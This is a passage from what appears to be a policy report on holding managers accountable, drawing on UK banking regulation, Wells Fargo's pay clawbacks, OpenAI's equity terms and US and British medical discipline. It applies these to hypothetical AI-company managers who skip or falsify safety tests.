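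Written duties made the case against Abarca easier to bring. TSB's records listed him as responsible for the relationship with SABIS and as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. His signed statement showed what he had told the board and when. These documents largely solved the problem of whom to blame for a group decision, but they could also concentrate too much blame on one person, since TSB's board, risk team and auditors had all examined the launch.

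The fine was small, at about five and a half weeks of Abarca's gross pay. The PRA first takes away any gain from the breach, and it found none. It then took 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the previous tax year, which came to £116,600, and reduced this by 30% because he settled.

Suppose a regulator applied the same method to the manager who skipped the safety test. Assume the manager's pay that year was $6 million, including the $4 million bonus. The manager would lose the bonus and another $900,000 before any discount. This would deter the violation only if the chance of detection exceeded 82%, compared with 29% for a clawback and a five-year industry bar.

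The regulators also acted only after the new platform failed. If it had worked, Abarca's statement to the board would have rested on the same weak evidence, but the PRA would have had much less reason to examine it.

### Jes Staley

In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but they let him keep his job. He was banned later, after he misled the FCA.

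In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Staley approved a reply that denied a close relationship and misstated when the two had last been in contact. But in emails he had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The FCA found that Staley had acted recklessly and without integrity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025).

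The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), it found that Staley had a clear motive to play down the relationship, had no reason at the time to expect the emails to become public, and had shown no remorse. The tribunal reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld deferred pay from him. A company's own penalty may therefore replace part of the regulator's instead of adding to it.

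The FCA (2025) order covers senior management and other influential roles in regulated finance, so Staley could still take a junior job at a bank or run a company in another industry. He had left Barclays in 2021, which limited the order's ability to prevent further misconduct there.

TSB's failure disrupted far more lives than Staley's letter did, yet only Staley received a ban. This difference is justified because regulators rely on senior managers to tell them the truth, and someone who misleads them once may later hide a more dangerous problem. Under the same approach, an AI manager who relied too readily on a supplier's test results might pay a fine, while one who falsely told a regulator that a system had passed its tests could lose the right to hold a senior role.

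### Does the regime change behaviour?

The main evidence is the PRA's 2020 evaluation, which surveyed 140 firms and received about 120 replies. Some 96% of the firms that replied, and 94% of their senior managers, said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold people to account.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, asks whether the PRA's optimism is premature and points out that the sample was less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. A bigger problem than sample size is that the firms were reporting on their own industry to their regulator, and the PRA acknowledged that this called for caution. A random sample of 120 would put the true share within about four percentage points of 96%.

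A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, is more independent because it asked bank employees about their bosses. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66% agreed in 2019. But the survey covered a wider group of employees by then, and it had no comparison group outside the regime. Pay records are less encouraging. Firms reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 for which they cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more common.

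The regime may also have made recruitment harder. Most firms told the PRA that they could still hire the people they needed, but some struggled to attract technology specialists from outside finance, partly because those skills were in high demand. An AI regime would depend heavily on the same kind of people.

### Few cases, and what they mean

Critics complain that regulators have punished few senior managers. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its 2020 evaluation, and most of the cases it had brought by then concerned breaches of older rules. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Many of these investigations may end without a penalty.

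Banks seldom report disciplining their own leaders either. They must tell the regulators when they punish someone for breaking the conduct rules with a written warning, suspension, dismissal or pay cut. The PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers in about four and a half years, out of roughly 7,850 senior roles. That is about 4.5 reports a year for every 10,000 roles, including those for written warnings. By comparison, FINRA bars about three in every 10,000 registered people from the brokerage industry each year. The two groups do very different jobs, but the PRA itself thought the number of reports looked modest.

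Defenders of the regime can reply that it mainly prevents violations, so if it works there should be few to punish. Firms may drop weak candidates when they expect the PRA to object, and managers who know exactly what they are responsible for may check more carefully. The PRA describes the regime as mainly a tool for supervisors, who increasingly ask banks to name the senior manager responsible for fixing a particular problem.

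The small number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that the regulator rarely catches it. One way to tell the difference would be to inspect a random sample of major decisions, including those that turned out well, and check whether the responsible manager had taken reasonable steps. This would show how often managers break the rules when no disaster reveals the breach. Researchers could also use the regime's staggered introduction. If it works, customer complaints and technology failures should have fallen first at banks and only later at the firms that joined in 2019. Other banking reforms took effect around the same time, so they might explain even a clear difference.

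A July 2025 proposal from HM Treasury could provide another comparison. It would let firms check candidates for some senior roles themselves and notify the regulators afterwards. If misconduct or serious failures then rose in those roles but not in roles that still needed approval, that would be good evidence that prior approval helps.

The Treasury also wants to remove the certification system from legislation so that the regulators can replace it with something more flexible. It says that annual checks cost firms a lot for limited benefit, and it aims to halve the burden of the whole regime. The PRA and FCA approved 6,394 applications for senior roles in the 2024–25 financial year, so there is probably room to concentrate on the riskiest ones. The case for dropping annual checks is weaker where one employee below senior level can do great damage, as an AI engineer might by falsifying a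 test.

### Senior managers and AI

The regime already applies when a bank uses AI, but managers have had little guidance on how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators for doing too little about AI risks. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The committee can't impose legal obligations, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

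In their April replies, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They argued that existing rules covered AI. The FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how the regime applies and to the Mills Review, its study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance.

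That review recommended adapting the current rules rather than replacing them. It also found that the senior managers regime would come under growing pressure as AI systems begin to act on behalf of firms and customers, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). A manager can question an employee before a decision, but an AI agent may make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews them. Whether a manager took reasonable steps might then depend on how thoroughly they tested the system before launch, what limits they set on it and how quickly they could switch it off.

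The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Days later, the FCA set out expectations for AI agents and reminded firms that legal obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. Managers therefore can't blame the software, but they can't tell from this principle alone how much testing would protect them from a fine. The TSB case offers one clue, since the PRA did not accept a supplier's hopeful letter as sufficient evidence.

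The Treasury told the committee that it expected to make its first decisions in 2026 on whether to designate major technology suppliers as "critical third parties", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would give financial regulators powers over the services that an AI company sells to banks, but the company's executives would still not need approval as senior managers.

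## Wells Fargo and the recovery of executive pay

An employer can sometimes take far more money from an executive than a regulator can. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, took about $136 million in pay from two executives after its staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, later collected about $43 million in fines from all the executives it charged. The bank could take so much mainly because it had not yet paid out most of the money.

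### The false accounts

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff targets for selling products such as checking accounts and credit cards. Its retail managers called their sales goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors. Staff who missed the targets risked criticism or dismissal, so some opened accounts without customers' consent and moved the customers' money into them to make them look genuine. The bank identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers may not have authorized, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the CFPB, the OCC and Los Angeles.

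By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices in five years, but its directors learned that figure only from the settlement. When the board's risk committee asked for the total in May 2015, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, reported 230 dismissals from one investigation. In fact, 1,229 people had left the division over sales violations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft for the meeting had said that about 1% of staff had lost their jobs this way, but someone deleted the figure during a conference call. The directors concluded that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had probably argued on the call, with Tolstedt's support, that the number was unreliable.

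The board already had the power to cut executives' bonuses, but it relied on management to tell it whether there was a reason to. In February 2014 and February 2015, the heads of risk and human resources advised the directors that sales problems did not justify adjusting pay. A year later the chief executive, John Stumpf, insisted that Tolstedt be paid on the same basis as the rest of his team. Several directors challenged him, but the pay committee gave in.

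### What the board took back

Senators berated Stumpf at a hearing on 20 September 2016, and the board made its first decisions five days later. Fortune (2016) wrote that the timing made the board look as if it had acted only under pressure.

| Executive | Pay the board took | Approximate value | Date of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumpf | Share awards that had not vested | $41 million | 25 September 2016 |
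| Stumpf | Incentive pay he had received in March 2016 | $28 million | 7 April 2017 |
| Tolstedt | Share awards that had not vested | $19 million | 25 September 2016 |
| Tolstedt | Stock options she had not exercised | $47 million | 7 April 2017 |

Shares vest when the employee gains a firm right to them. About $60 million of the total had not vested, so cancelling it was malus rather than clawback. Stumpf's $28 million was the only part an executive had already received. But Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the bank did not expect to need a cheque from him, because its chairman said it could "capture" the sum from a retirement plan that had not yet paid out.

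Tolstedt's options were harder to secure. She had announced her retirement that summer, and Fortune (2016) reported that she would keep $124.6 million in shares and options because she was technically retiring. If the bank had fired her, she would have forfeited at least $45 million. On 25 September the directors decided that they had grounds to fire her. They offered to withdraw the dismissal notice if she promised not to exercise her options until their investigation ended, and she agreed two days later. Without that agreement, she could have cashed in the options during the six-month investigation, and the bank would have had to sue to recover the money.

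The board also cut about $32 million from the pay of eight other senior executives, including the heads of risk, law, human resources and audit. It held them collectively responsible for the bank's operational and reputational risks. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total for everyone affected at more than $180 million.

### What the executives kept

Stumpf lost more than $70 million but kept shares worth over $80 million and a pension worth $22.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). He had also collected more than $60 million in salary and bonuses at the bank. He therefore lost about 30% of these amounts combined, although the total mixes cash earned over many years with shares valued later. Tolstedt lost a little over half of the $124.6 million Fortune had counted, though the value of her options changed in the meantime.

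Both executives lost pay regardless of how much they had gained from the false accounts. The bank also cancelled awards for unrelated work, so an executive could lose more than they had gained from the misconduct. This deters more than recovering the gain alone.

### Fines and bans from regulators

The OCC fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life in January 2020, more than three years after he resigned. He later paid the SEC $2.5 million. The OCC banned Tolstedt in March 2023 and fined her $17 million (OCC, 2023). She also agreed to pay the SEC a $3 million penalty and about $1.9 million in gains and interest, and accepted a permanent officer-and-director bar. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years of probation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023). Both executives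 had left the industry years before their bans began, so the bans prevented little.

The case against Russ Anderson more closely resembles that of a manager who hides a test result. The OCC accused her of misleading its examiners in 2015 and of pressing successfully to have the dismissal figures removed from the report that went to the risk committee and the OCC. She denied the allegations. In January 2025, five years after charging her, the OCC ordered her to pay $10 million and banned her from banking.

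She appealed to a federal court, and in October 2025 the OCC dropped the ban and settled without a payment, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. If she works at a bank again, she must show the settlement order to its president or chief executive. Two former audit executives had already settled for a combined $150,000, down from $8.5 million. The judge who first heard the cases, now retired, speculated that the agency no longer expected appeals courts to support it. Wells Fargo's insurance paid for all three people's defence lawyers, who probably billed tens of millions of dollars.

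An OCC spokesperson said that the bank had clawed back millions of dollars of Russ Anderson's pay. The clawback stood even though the regulator's fine did not. A company can cancel unvested shares under its own contracts without first winning a hearing. This makes the sanction fast, but the accused person may never get an independent hearing unless they sue.

### Accounting triggers

Wells Fargo's own clawback policy was broad enough to let the bank recover pay from Stumpf without a material restatement of its results, as Fortune (2016) noted. The two main federal clawback rules would not have allowed this, because both apply only when a company has to correct its published accounts.

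The older rule is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also hand over profits from selling the company's shares in that period. This applies even if the misconduct was not their own. In 2011 the former chief executive of CSK Auto, a car-parts retailer, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. Only the SEC can enforce the section, so shareholders cannot sue under it.

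SEC Rule 10D-1, adopted in October 2022, is broader. It requires companies listed on US exchanges to recover excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers for "the three completed fiscal years" before an accounting restatement became necessary (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2022). If an executive received a $3 million bonus based on reported profits but would have received $2 million on the corrected figures, the company must recover $1 million, before tax. Recovery is on a "no-fault" basis (Mayer Brown, 2022), meaning it applies regardless of who made the mistake, because the SEC reasoned that the executive never earned the excess. Boards can collect by cancelling unvested awards or withholding unpaid bonuses, according to the Center On Executive Compensation, an employers' group that lobbied for this discretion.

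Neither rule fits a scandal like Wells Fargo's. The bank's directors did not think the sales abuses had a material effect on its accounts. It expected to refund customers at least $2.5 million in fees, a tiny sum for a bank with $1.9 trillion in assets.

A safety violation would usually fall outside Rule 10D-1 for the same reason. If the manager skips a test and the company releases the model on time, customers still pay for it and the company can report that revenue accurately. If the model later causes a disaster, the cost would normally appear in the accounts for that later period, and the earlier accounts would still be correct. Even after a restatement, the rule would not apply to this manager, who is not an executive officer and whose bonus depends on a launch date rather than a financial result. The rule also does not cover ordinary shares that vest with time, or companies with no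 securities listed on a US exchange.

Outsiders may soon learn less about the pay of executives in Tolstedt's position. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to focus companies' pay disclosures mainly on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The current rules remain in force while the agency takes comments.

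### British malus and deferral

British rules tie bankers' bonuses to conduct and risk as well as financial results. Banks must be able to cancel or recover variable pay if there is reasonable evidence of an employee's misbehaviour or material error, or if the business suffers a material failure of risk management. An equivalent rule for AI companies would let a company cancel or recover the bonus of a manager who skipped a safety test, even if the model proved harmless.

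The British rules also generally require banks to hold back at least 40% of the bonus of any employee whose work can significantly affect the bank's risks, and to pay it in instalments over several years. In October 2025 regulators cut the longest waiting period, which applies to senior managers, from eight years to four. The bank can still demand money back for at least seven years after making the award, or ten if a senior manager is under investigation when the seven years end.

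After the fourth year, however, the bank may have to recover money that the manager has already spent. Cases can take longer than that. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's failed launch. A bank can protect itself by freezing deferred pay during an investigation, as long as the investigation starts before the pay is released. Barclays, for example, still had deferred pay to withhold from Staley.

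### Triggers tied to safety or security

Boeing widened its clawback policy after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The policy lets the board recover incentive pay from an executive who breaks a law or company rule in a way that compromises product safety, or who negligently supervises someone else who does. The violation must have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, serious harm to the company, its customers or the public. This wording is close to what an AI company would need, because the board could act on a dangerous breach before anyone was hurt.

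A board can choose not to use even a broad clawback policy, and much of an executive's wealth may already be impossible to recover. Dennis Muilenburg, who led Boeing during both 737 MAX crashes, forfeited unvested stock worth about $14.6 million when he lost the job in 2019. He was still entitled to about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

Microsoft reduces executives' pay before paying it out, but a security penalty that applies only to cash is weak when most of the pay is in stock. In 2024, after damaging intrusions by foreign hackers, the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

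### Studies of clawbacks

Lilian Chan and three co-authors examined US companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily, before Rule 10D-1 made them compulsory. They reported in 2012 that after adoption, these companies restated their accounts less often relative to other companies. Auditors also charged them less, and investors responded more strongly to their earnings announcements, which suggests that both had more confidence in the figures.

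But the number of restatements is an awkward measure of success. If correcting an old error costs executives their bonuses, they have a reason to argue that it doesn't need correcting. Fewer restatements could mean fewer errors or more unacknowledged ones. A laboratory that took back bonuses after every recorded safety incident would create the same incentive to record fewer.

Chan and her co-authors reported a different kind of evasion in 2015. Managers who want to report higher profits can adjust accounting estimates or change the business itself, for instance by cutting research. Compared with similar companies that had no clawback, adopters relied less on accounting estimates and more on changes to the business, so the total amount of earnings management did not fall. Their profits and share prices improved for a while, but the gains reversed after three years. An AI manager who would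 lose a bonus for skipping a named test might likewise run it in a form the model is sure to pass.

Ilona Babenko and co-authors studied the terms of clawback policies at large US companies and linked adoption to lower company risk, as executives made more cautious investment and financing decisions. The study measured risk to the business, and reducing that risk could make the public more or less safe. An executive might delay an untested model to avoid a scandal, or release it early to secure the company's revenue.

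Selection bias could affect all three results. A board that voluntarily adopts a clawback may already be tightening its financial controls, or may have hired a more careful chief executive, and either change could reduce restatements by itself. Matching companies by size and past performance does not remove differences that researchers cannot observe. Compulsory adoption reduces this problem, but Rule 10D-1 applied to almost every listed US company at once, which left few similar companies for comparison. An AI regulator could learn more by introducing pay rules in stages and choosing the order of companies at random.

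### Shares in AI companies

Staff at frontier developers receive much of their pay as shares or similar rights, often vesting over about four years. The company can cancel unvested shares with a bookkeeping entry if the contract allows it. Once shares have vested, the employee usually owns them outright, though a private company may still control when they can be sold. After a sale, the company has to recover cash from the employee, part of which has already gone in tax. Staff can sell before a stock market listing, as OpenAI's current and former employees did in October 2025, when they sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single transaction.

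Withholding deferred pay is also legally easier than recovering pay. California, home to several leading laboratories, generally forbids employers to take back wages they have paid. But in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) the state's supreme court allowed a company to keep restricted shares that an employee lost by resigning before they vested, because he had not earned them.

Suppose the manager who skipped the test receives the $4 million bonus in shares, with a quarter vesting at the end of each year. If the company learns of the violation after 18 months, it can cancel $3 million. After three and a half years, it can cancel only $1 million. If nothing vests until the end of the fourth year, the company can cancel the full $4 million at either date.

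The company could deter more by also cancelling shares that the manager earned for other work, as Wells Fargo did. If the manager has another $8 million in unvested shares, they risk losing $12 million to gain $4 million, and the break-even chance of detection falls to 33%. That is close to the 29% for a clawback combined with a five-year industry bar. However, the deterrent weakens as shares vest or if the manager expects to leave soon.

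Deferring pay has drawbacks. Compensation consultants told Fortune that more clawbacks could make it harder for banks to attract talent with bonuses, and AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. A rival could also replace the shares a manager would forfeit by leaving, which would free the manager from the old company's malus terms. British rules address this by allowing replacement awards to be reduced for misconduct at the previous bank. Large shareholdings can also make a dangerous launch more tempting if it would raise the share price.

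### OpenAI's leavers

A company can use its power over equity to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, declined to sign and believed that this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

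Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published documents that gave the company such powers, some of which bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual.

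The threat could silence former employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not be sure that it wouldn't. This would weaken every other sanction that depends on detection. If fear of losing their shares keeps witnesses quiet and cuts the chance of detection from 30% to 10%, even the clawback and five-year industry bar together no longer deter the manager from skipping the test.

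A laboratory could reduce this danger by limiting forfeiture to specified violations, such as skipping a required test or falsifying its result, and by stating that criticism and reports to regulators can never trigger it. Independent directors would also need to get test records and dismissal figures directly from the staff who keep them. For years, Wells Fargo's directors had the power to cut pay but did not know how many people the bank had fired.

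## Doctors on probation, under supervision or struck off

Medical regulators often control how doctors work after sanctioning them, which a company cannot do by taking back an executive's pay. They can let a doctor who gave poor care keep practising while another doctor reads a sample of the patient records and reports any problems. Researchers have followed some of these doctors for years, but few studies separate the effect of supervision from everything else that happened to them.

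### The range of orders

Each US state has a medical board that licenses doctors, and only the board can take a licence away or attach conditions to it. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) investigates doctors and refers serious cases to a separate tribunal. The tribunal decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired and, if so, what to do about it.

| Order | US medical board | British tribunal |
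|---|---|---|
| Reprimand or warning | A public reprimand, with no limit on practice | A warning, but only if the doctor's fitness to practise is not impaired |
| Conditions | Limits on the licence, such as a ban on prescribing certain drugs | Up to three years, renewable |
| Probation | The board revokes or suspends the licence but puts that order on hold while the doctor obeys conditions, often for several years | No separate order |
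| Suspension | A fixed term, or immediately in an emergency | Up to 12 months, renewable |
| Loss of licence | Revocation, though the doctor can later ask for the licence back | Erasure from the register ("striking off"), though the doctor can apply to return after five years |

Medical boards in the United States mostly impose sanctions much less severe than revoking a licence. They disciplined 4,081 physicians in 2017, restricting the licences of 1,343 and reprimanding 1,147, according to *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* (2022).

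Since 24 November 2025, British tribunals have had more detailed guidance, which recommends a range of sanctions for eight types of case depending on how much risk the doctor poses to the public (GMC, 2025). For dishonesty, it recommends a suspension of up to three months if the risk is low, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), and three to nine months if it is medium, according to the law firm Carson McDowell (2025). For sexual misconduct, the range in high-risk cases is from a 12-month suspension to being struck off, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. Tribunals can depart from these ranges if they explain why.

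A doctor who told a minor lie will usually be suspended, because the tribunal can't issue a warning once it has found impairment, and conditions do little about dishonesty. A barrister at 2 Hare Court suggested that a month's suspension might be enough in such cases.

Critics in both countries think the sanctions are too light. Allensworth and Gallagher found that doctors hold most of the seats on nearly every US board, which may make boards reluctant to end a colleague's career. Their *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (2024) compared decisions in one US state with decisions in Britain and concluded that the British outcomes were "more appropriately harsh". But British tribunals imposed lighter sanctions than the GMC had asked for in nearly a quarter of 46 sexual misconduct cases, according to the BBC's *New guidance on doctors' sexual misconduct cases*. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal refused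 to replace a surgeon's suspension with erasure (Etherington, 2026, *Sanctions Guidance is not a score sheet*).

### A supervision order in California

In November 2016 the Medical Board of California approved a settlement that put a doctor on probation. He could not prescribe the most tightly controlled legal drugs until he had passed a course on prescribing, and he could not recommend medical marijuana at all. He had to log every controlled drug and complete 40 hours of courses, half of them on chronic pain. A monitor certified in pain medicine had to report to the board every quarter, according to the board's later decision, which the website LymeScience (2020) republished.

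California builds disciplinary orders for doctors from a manual of standard conditions, which the Medical Board of California (2016) describes as guidelines rather than binding standards. Under the standard monitoring condition, the doctor has 30 days to propose a monitor, whom the board must approve. The monitor must work in the same field and have no business or personal relationship with the doctor. FINRA's heightened supervision usually relies on someone at the broker's own firm, who has more reason to be lenient.

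The doctor pays the monitor, and pays the board a yearly charge for running the probation. This saves public money, but the monitor has a reason to keep the doctor happy, since the doctor pays them. A regulator could reduce that conflict by choosing the monitor itself and billing the doctor.

The monitor can inspect any patient record during business hours and must tell the board whether the doctor is practising safely. If the doctor has no approved monitor after 60 days, the board can order them to stop practising within three days. The board can also forbid solo practice, so that colleagues see the doctor's work between the monitor's visits.

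After any violation, the board can hold a hearing, end the probation and carry out the revocation it had put on hold. It only has to prove the violation, not reargue the original case. A doctor can't wait out probation by not working, because the board does not count periods of "non-practice" towards the term. It has defined these as months with less than 40 hours of patient care, teaching or similar work, according to JD Supra (2017).

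### What the monitor samples

CPEP, a non-profit organization in Colorado, monitors doctors for boards in many states. *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* describes its method. CPEP selects charts by a standard protocol, so the doctor cannot pick only the best ones. The monitor is a certified specialist in the same field who does not know the doctor's disciplinary history. They give each chart one of four ratings:

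1. The care met the accepted standard.
2. The care met the standard with qualifications.
3. The notes were too poor to judge the care.
4. The care fell below the standard.

A second reviewer checks every chart that receives a 4. If the two reviewers disagree, CPEP's medical director decides.

Between 2010 and 2019, CPEP's monitors read 2,073 charts from 34 physicians, or roughly four or five charts per physician per month. A sample of that size will probably find common problems but miss rare ones. If 5% of a doctor's charts show substandard care, a monitor who reads 15 randomly chosen charts a quarter has a 54% chance of finding at least one of them in a quarter and a 95% chance over a year. If only one chart in 1,000 shows substandard care, the chance over a year is about 6%.

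Another weakness of chart review is that the doctor writes the charts. Washington State partly addresses this by sending staff to the practice to collect records and interview the doctor and employees. The Washington Medical Commission carries out about 60 of these reviews a year, and each doctor typically has at least two during the term of the order.

CPEP also compared two groups of doctors it monitored. Thirteen had first completed its assessment and a personal education plan, which included regular meetings with a specialist. Care fell below the standard in 3% of their charts, compared with 14% for the 21 doctors who went straight into monitoring. Poor notes made it impossible to judge another 6% of charts in the first group and 20% in the second.

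The ratings are more credible because the monitors did not know which doctors had been through the education programme. But boards decided who went into each group, and the education group included only doctors who had finished the programme successfully. The groups were also so small that two or three careless doctors could explain much of the gap. The comparison does not test whether monitoring itself helps, because CPEP monitored both groups.

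### How often disciplined doctors offend again

The best-known figures come from a 2007 study of US medical boards by Grant and Alfred. According to *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022), the study found that 9.7% of physicians offended again after a mild sanction and more than 20% after a medium or severe one. The higher rate doesn't mean that severe sanctions backfire, because boards reserve them for worse offenders and doctors on probation can break conditions that reprimanded doctors don't have.

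Grant and Alfred also found that boards punished similar violations very differently, according to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*. Researchers could use that variation to compare sanctions more fairly, by looking at the later records of similar doctors who received a reprimand in one state and probation in another.

A newer study, *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), examined 975 clinicians whom Washington State disciplined between 2008 and 2020. The state disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again during that period. Almost half of the later discipline was for breaking an earlier order rather than for new misconduct. Such a breach can be an early warning but can also be trivial, such as missing a single drug test because the laboratory closed early.

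US boards took action against 3,342 physicians in 2020, or about one in 300 licensed physicians. At that rate, an ordinary doctor has about a 2% chance of being disciplined over six years, which is roughly the average follow-up in Washington if first offences were spread evenly over time. The repeat rate is therefore about three times the ordinary risk, or less than twice excluding breaches of earlier orders. This difference is a weak case for banning everyone disciplined once, since most would not have been disciplined again.

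However, disciplinary records miss a lot of misconduct. The repeat offenders in Washington had received an average of 3.2 complaints before their first sanction, which came 7.3 years after a complaint. Some of the doctors with only one sanction may have reoffended without the state having acted yet.

Other studies give rates that look very different:

- **California:** PBI Education, a company that teaches remedial courses in ethics and professional boundaries, followed 210 of its graduates for six to 11 years. Only 2.9% repeated the original misconduct, and another 6.7% did something else wrong. But PBI was studying its own courses and left out everyone who had failed them.
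- **Canada:** 51 physicians committed 64 repeat offences, which made up 19% of all the offences in a study that Medical Xpress (2011) reported.
- **United States:** 55% of the physicians disciplined between 2011 and 2020 had already received at least one public sanction, according to *The Challenge of Moving Towards Data-Driven Regulation* (2022).

The 55% figure is so high partly because it measures the share of disciplined doctors who had been sanctioned before, rather than the share who go on to be sanctioned again. It also counts reciprocal actions, in which one state disciplines a doctor because another state already has, so a single offence can produce several sanctions.

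North Carolina's medical board hired consultants to study 462 clinicians with prescribing cases and find out which sanctions work. The consultants couldn't tell, because staff had recorded most of the important details in written notes that were hard to search by computer. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording the type of violation, the level of culpability and the sanction in a standard form from the first case.

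### Doctors treated for addiction

The most encouraging results come from programmes for doctors addicted to alcohol or drugs. The doctor signs a contract, usually for five years, agreeing to treatment, random drug tests and supervision at work. Anyone who refuses or relapses may lose their licence.

*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan et al., 2008) examined 904 physicians in 16 such programmes. Five years after the contracts began, 79% of the 802 physicians the researchers could track had an unrestricted licence and were working. Another 11% had lost their licence and 4% had died. Of those who completed treatment and returned to supervised practice, 81% never tested positive, according to *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions*.

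The 81% leaves out the 155 doctors who failed the programme, usually early in treatment. If they are included, about 65% of the 802 doctors finished treatment and then had no positive tests. A smaller Canadian study by Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues (2008) found that 71% of 100 monitored doctors in Ontario had no known relapse.

McLellan and co-authors had no control group, so their study can't show how many of these doctors would have recovered without monitoring. They also chose the 16 programmes deliberately rather than at random, which may have favoured well-run ones. The doctors themselves had unusually strong reasons to recover, and most could probably afford good treatment.

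The gap between doctors who finished their contracts and those who did not is even harder to interpret. After five years, 95% of those who finished still had a licence. Of those who did not finish, 21% still had a licence and 17% had died. Relapse is a common reason for leaving a programme, so much of this gap may reflect how ill the doctors were.

Unlike chart review, the programmes' random urine tests give a fairly objective result within days, and the doctor can't predict when they will happen. Frequent testing is likely to reveal a relapse, so the threat to the doctor's licence is credible.

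### Moving to another state

US doctors need a licence in each state where they practise, so a doctor in trouble in one state could once move to another where nobody knew about it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. It records malpractice payments, licence sanctions and restrictions on a doctor's right to treat patients at a hospital. Hospitals must check it before they let a doctor work there, and every two years afterwards. Unlike FINRA's BrokerCheck, it doesn't let the public look up a named person.

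The Data Bank depends on reports from organizations that may prefer not to make them. Hospitals don't have to report restrictions that last 30 days or less, and by the end of 2007, nearly half of US hospitals had never reported one of any length. A malpractice settlement can also go unreported if it names the hospital or company but not the doctor.

Even when hospitals do report, boards may not act. In *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, Levine, Oshel and Wolfe examined Data Bank records from 1990 to 2009. Of 10,672 physicians with at least one hospital restriction, only 45% had also received a sanction from a state board. Some of the other physicians' restrictions may not have justified a board sanction, but hospitals rarely restrict doctors over trivial matters.

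*Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on where troubled doctors go. The study followed 480,894 US physicians between 2008 and 2015. About 2% had two or more paid malpractice claims, and they accounted for 39% of all the claims. Doctors with many claims were no more likely than others to move to a new area or state.

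Studdert and colleagues think the Data Bank probably helped to prevent such moves, but they did not test this. Doctors with paid claims also have far less reason to try another state than doctors whose licences have been revoked. Nearly 93% of the doctors with five or more paid claims were still practising, so most had no need to move.

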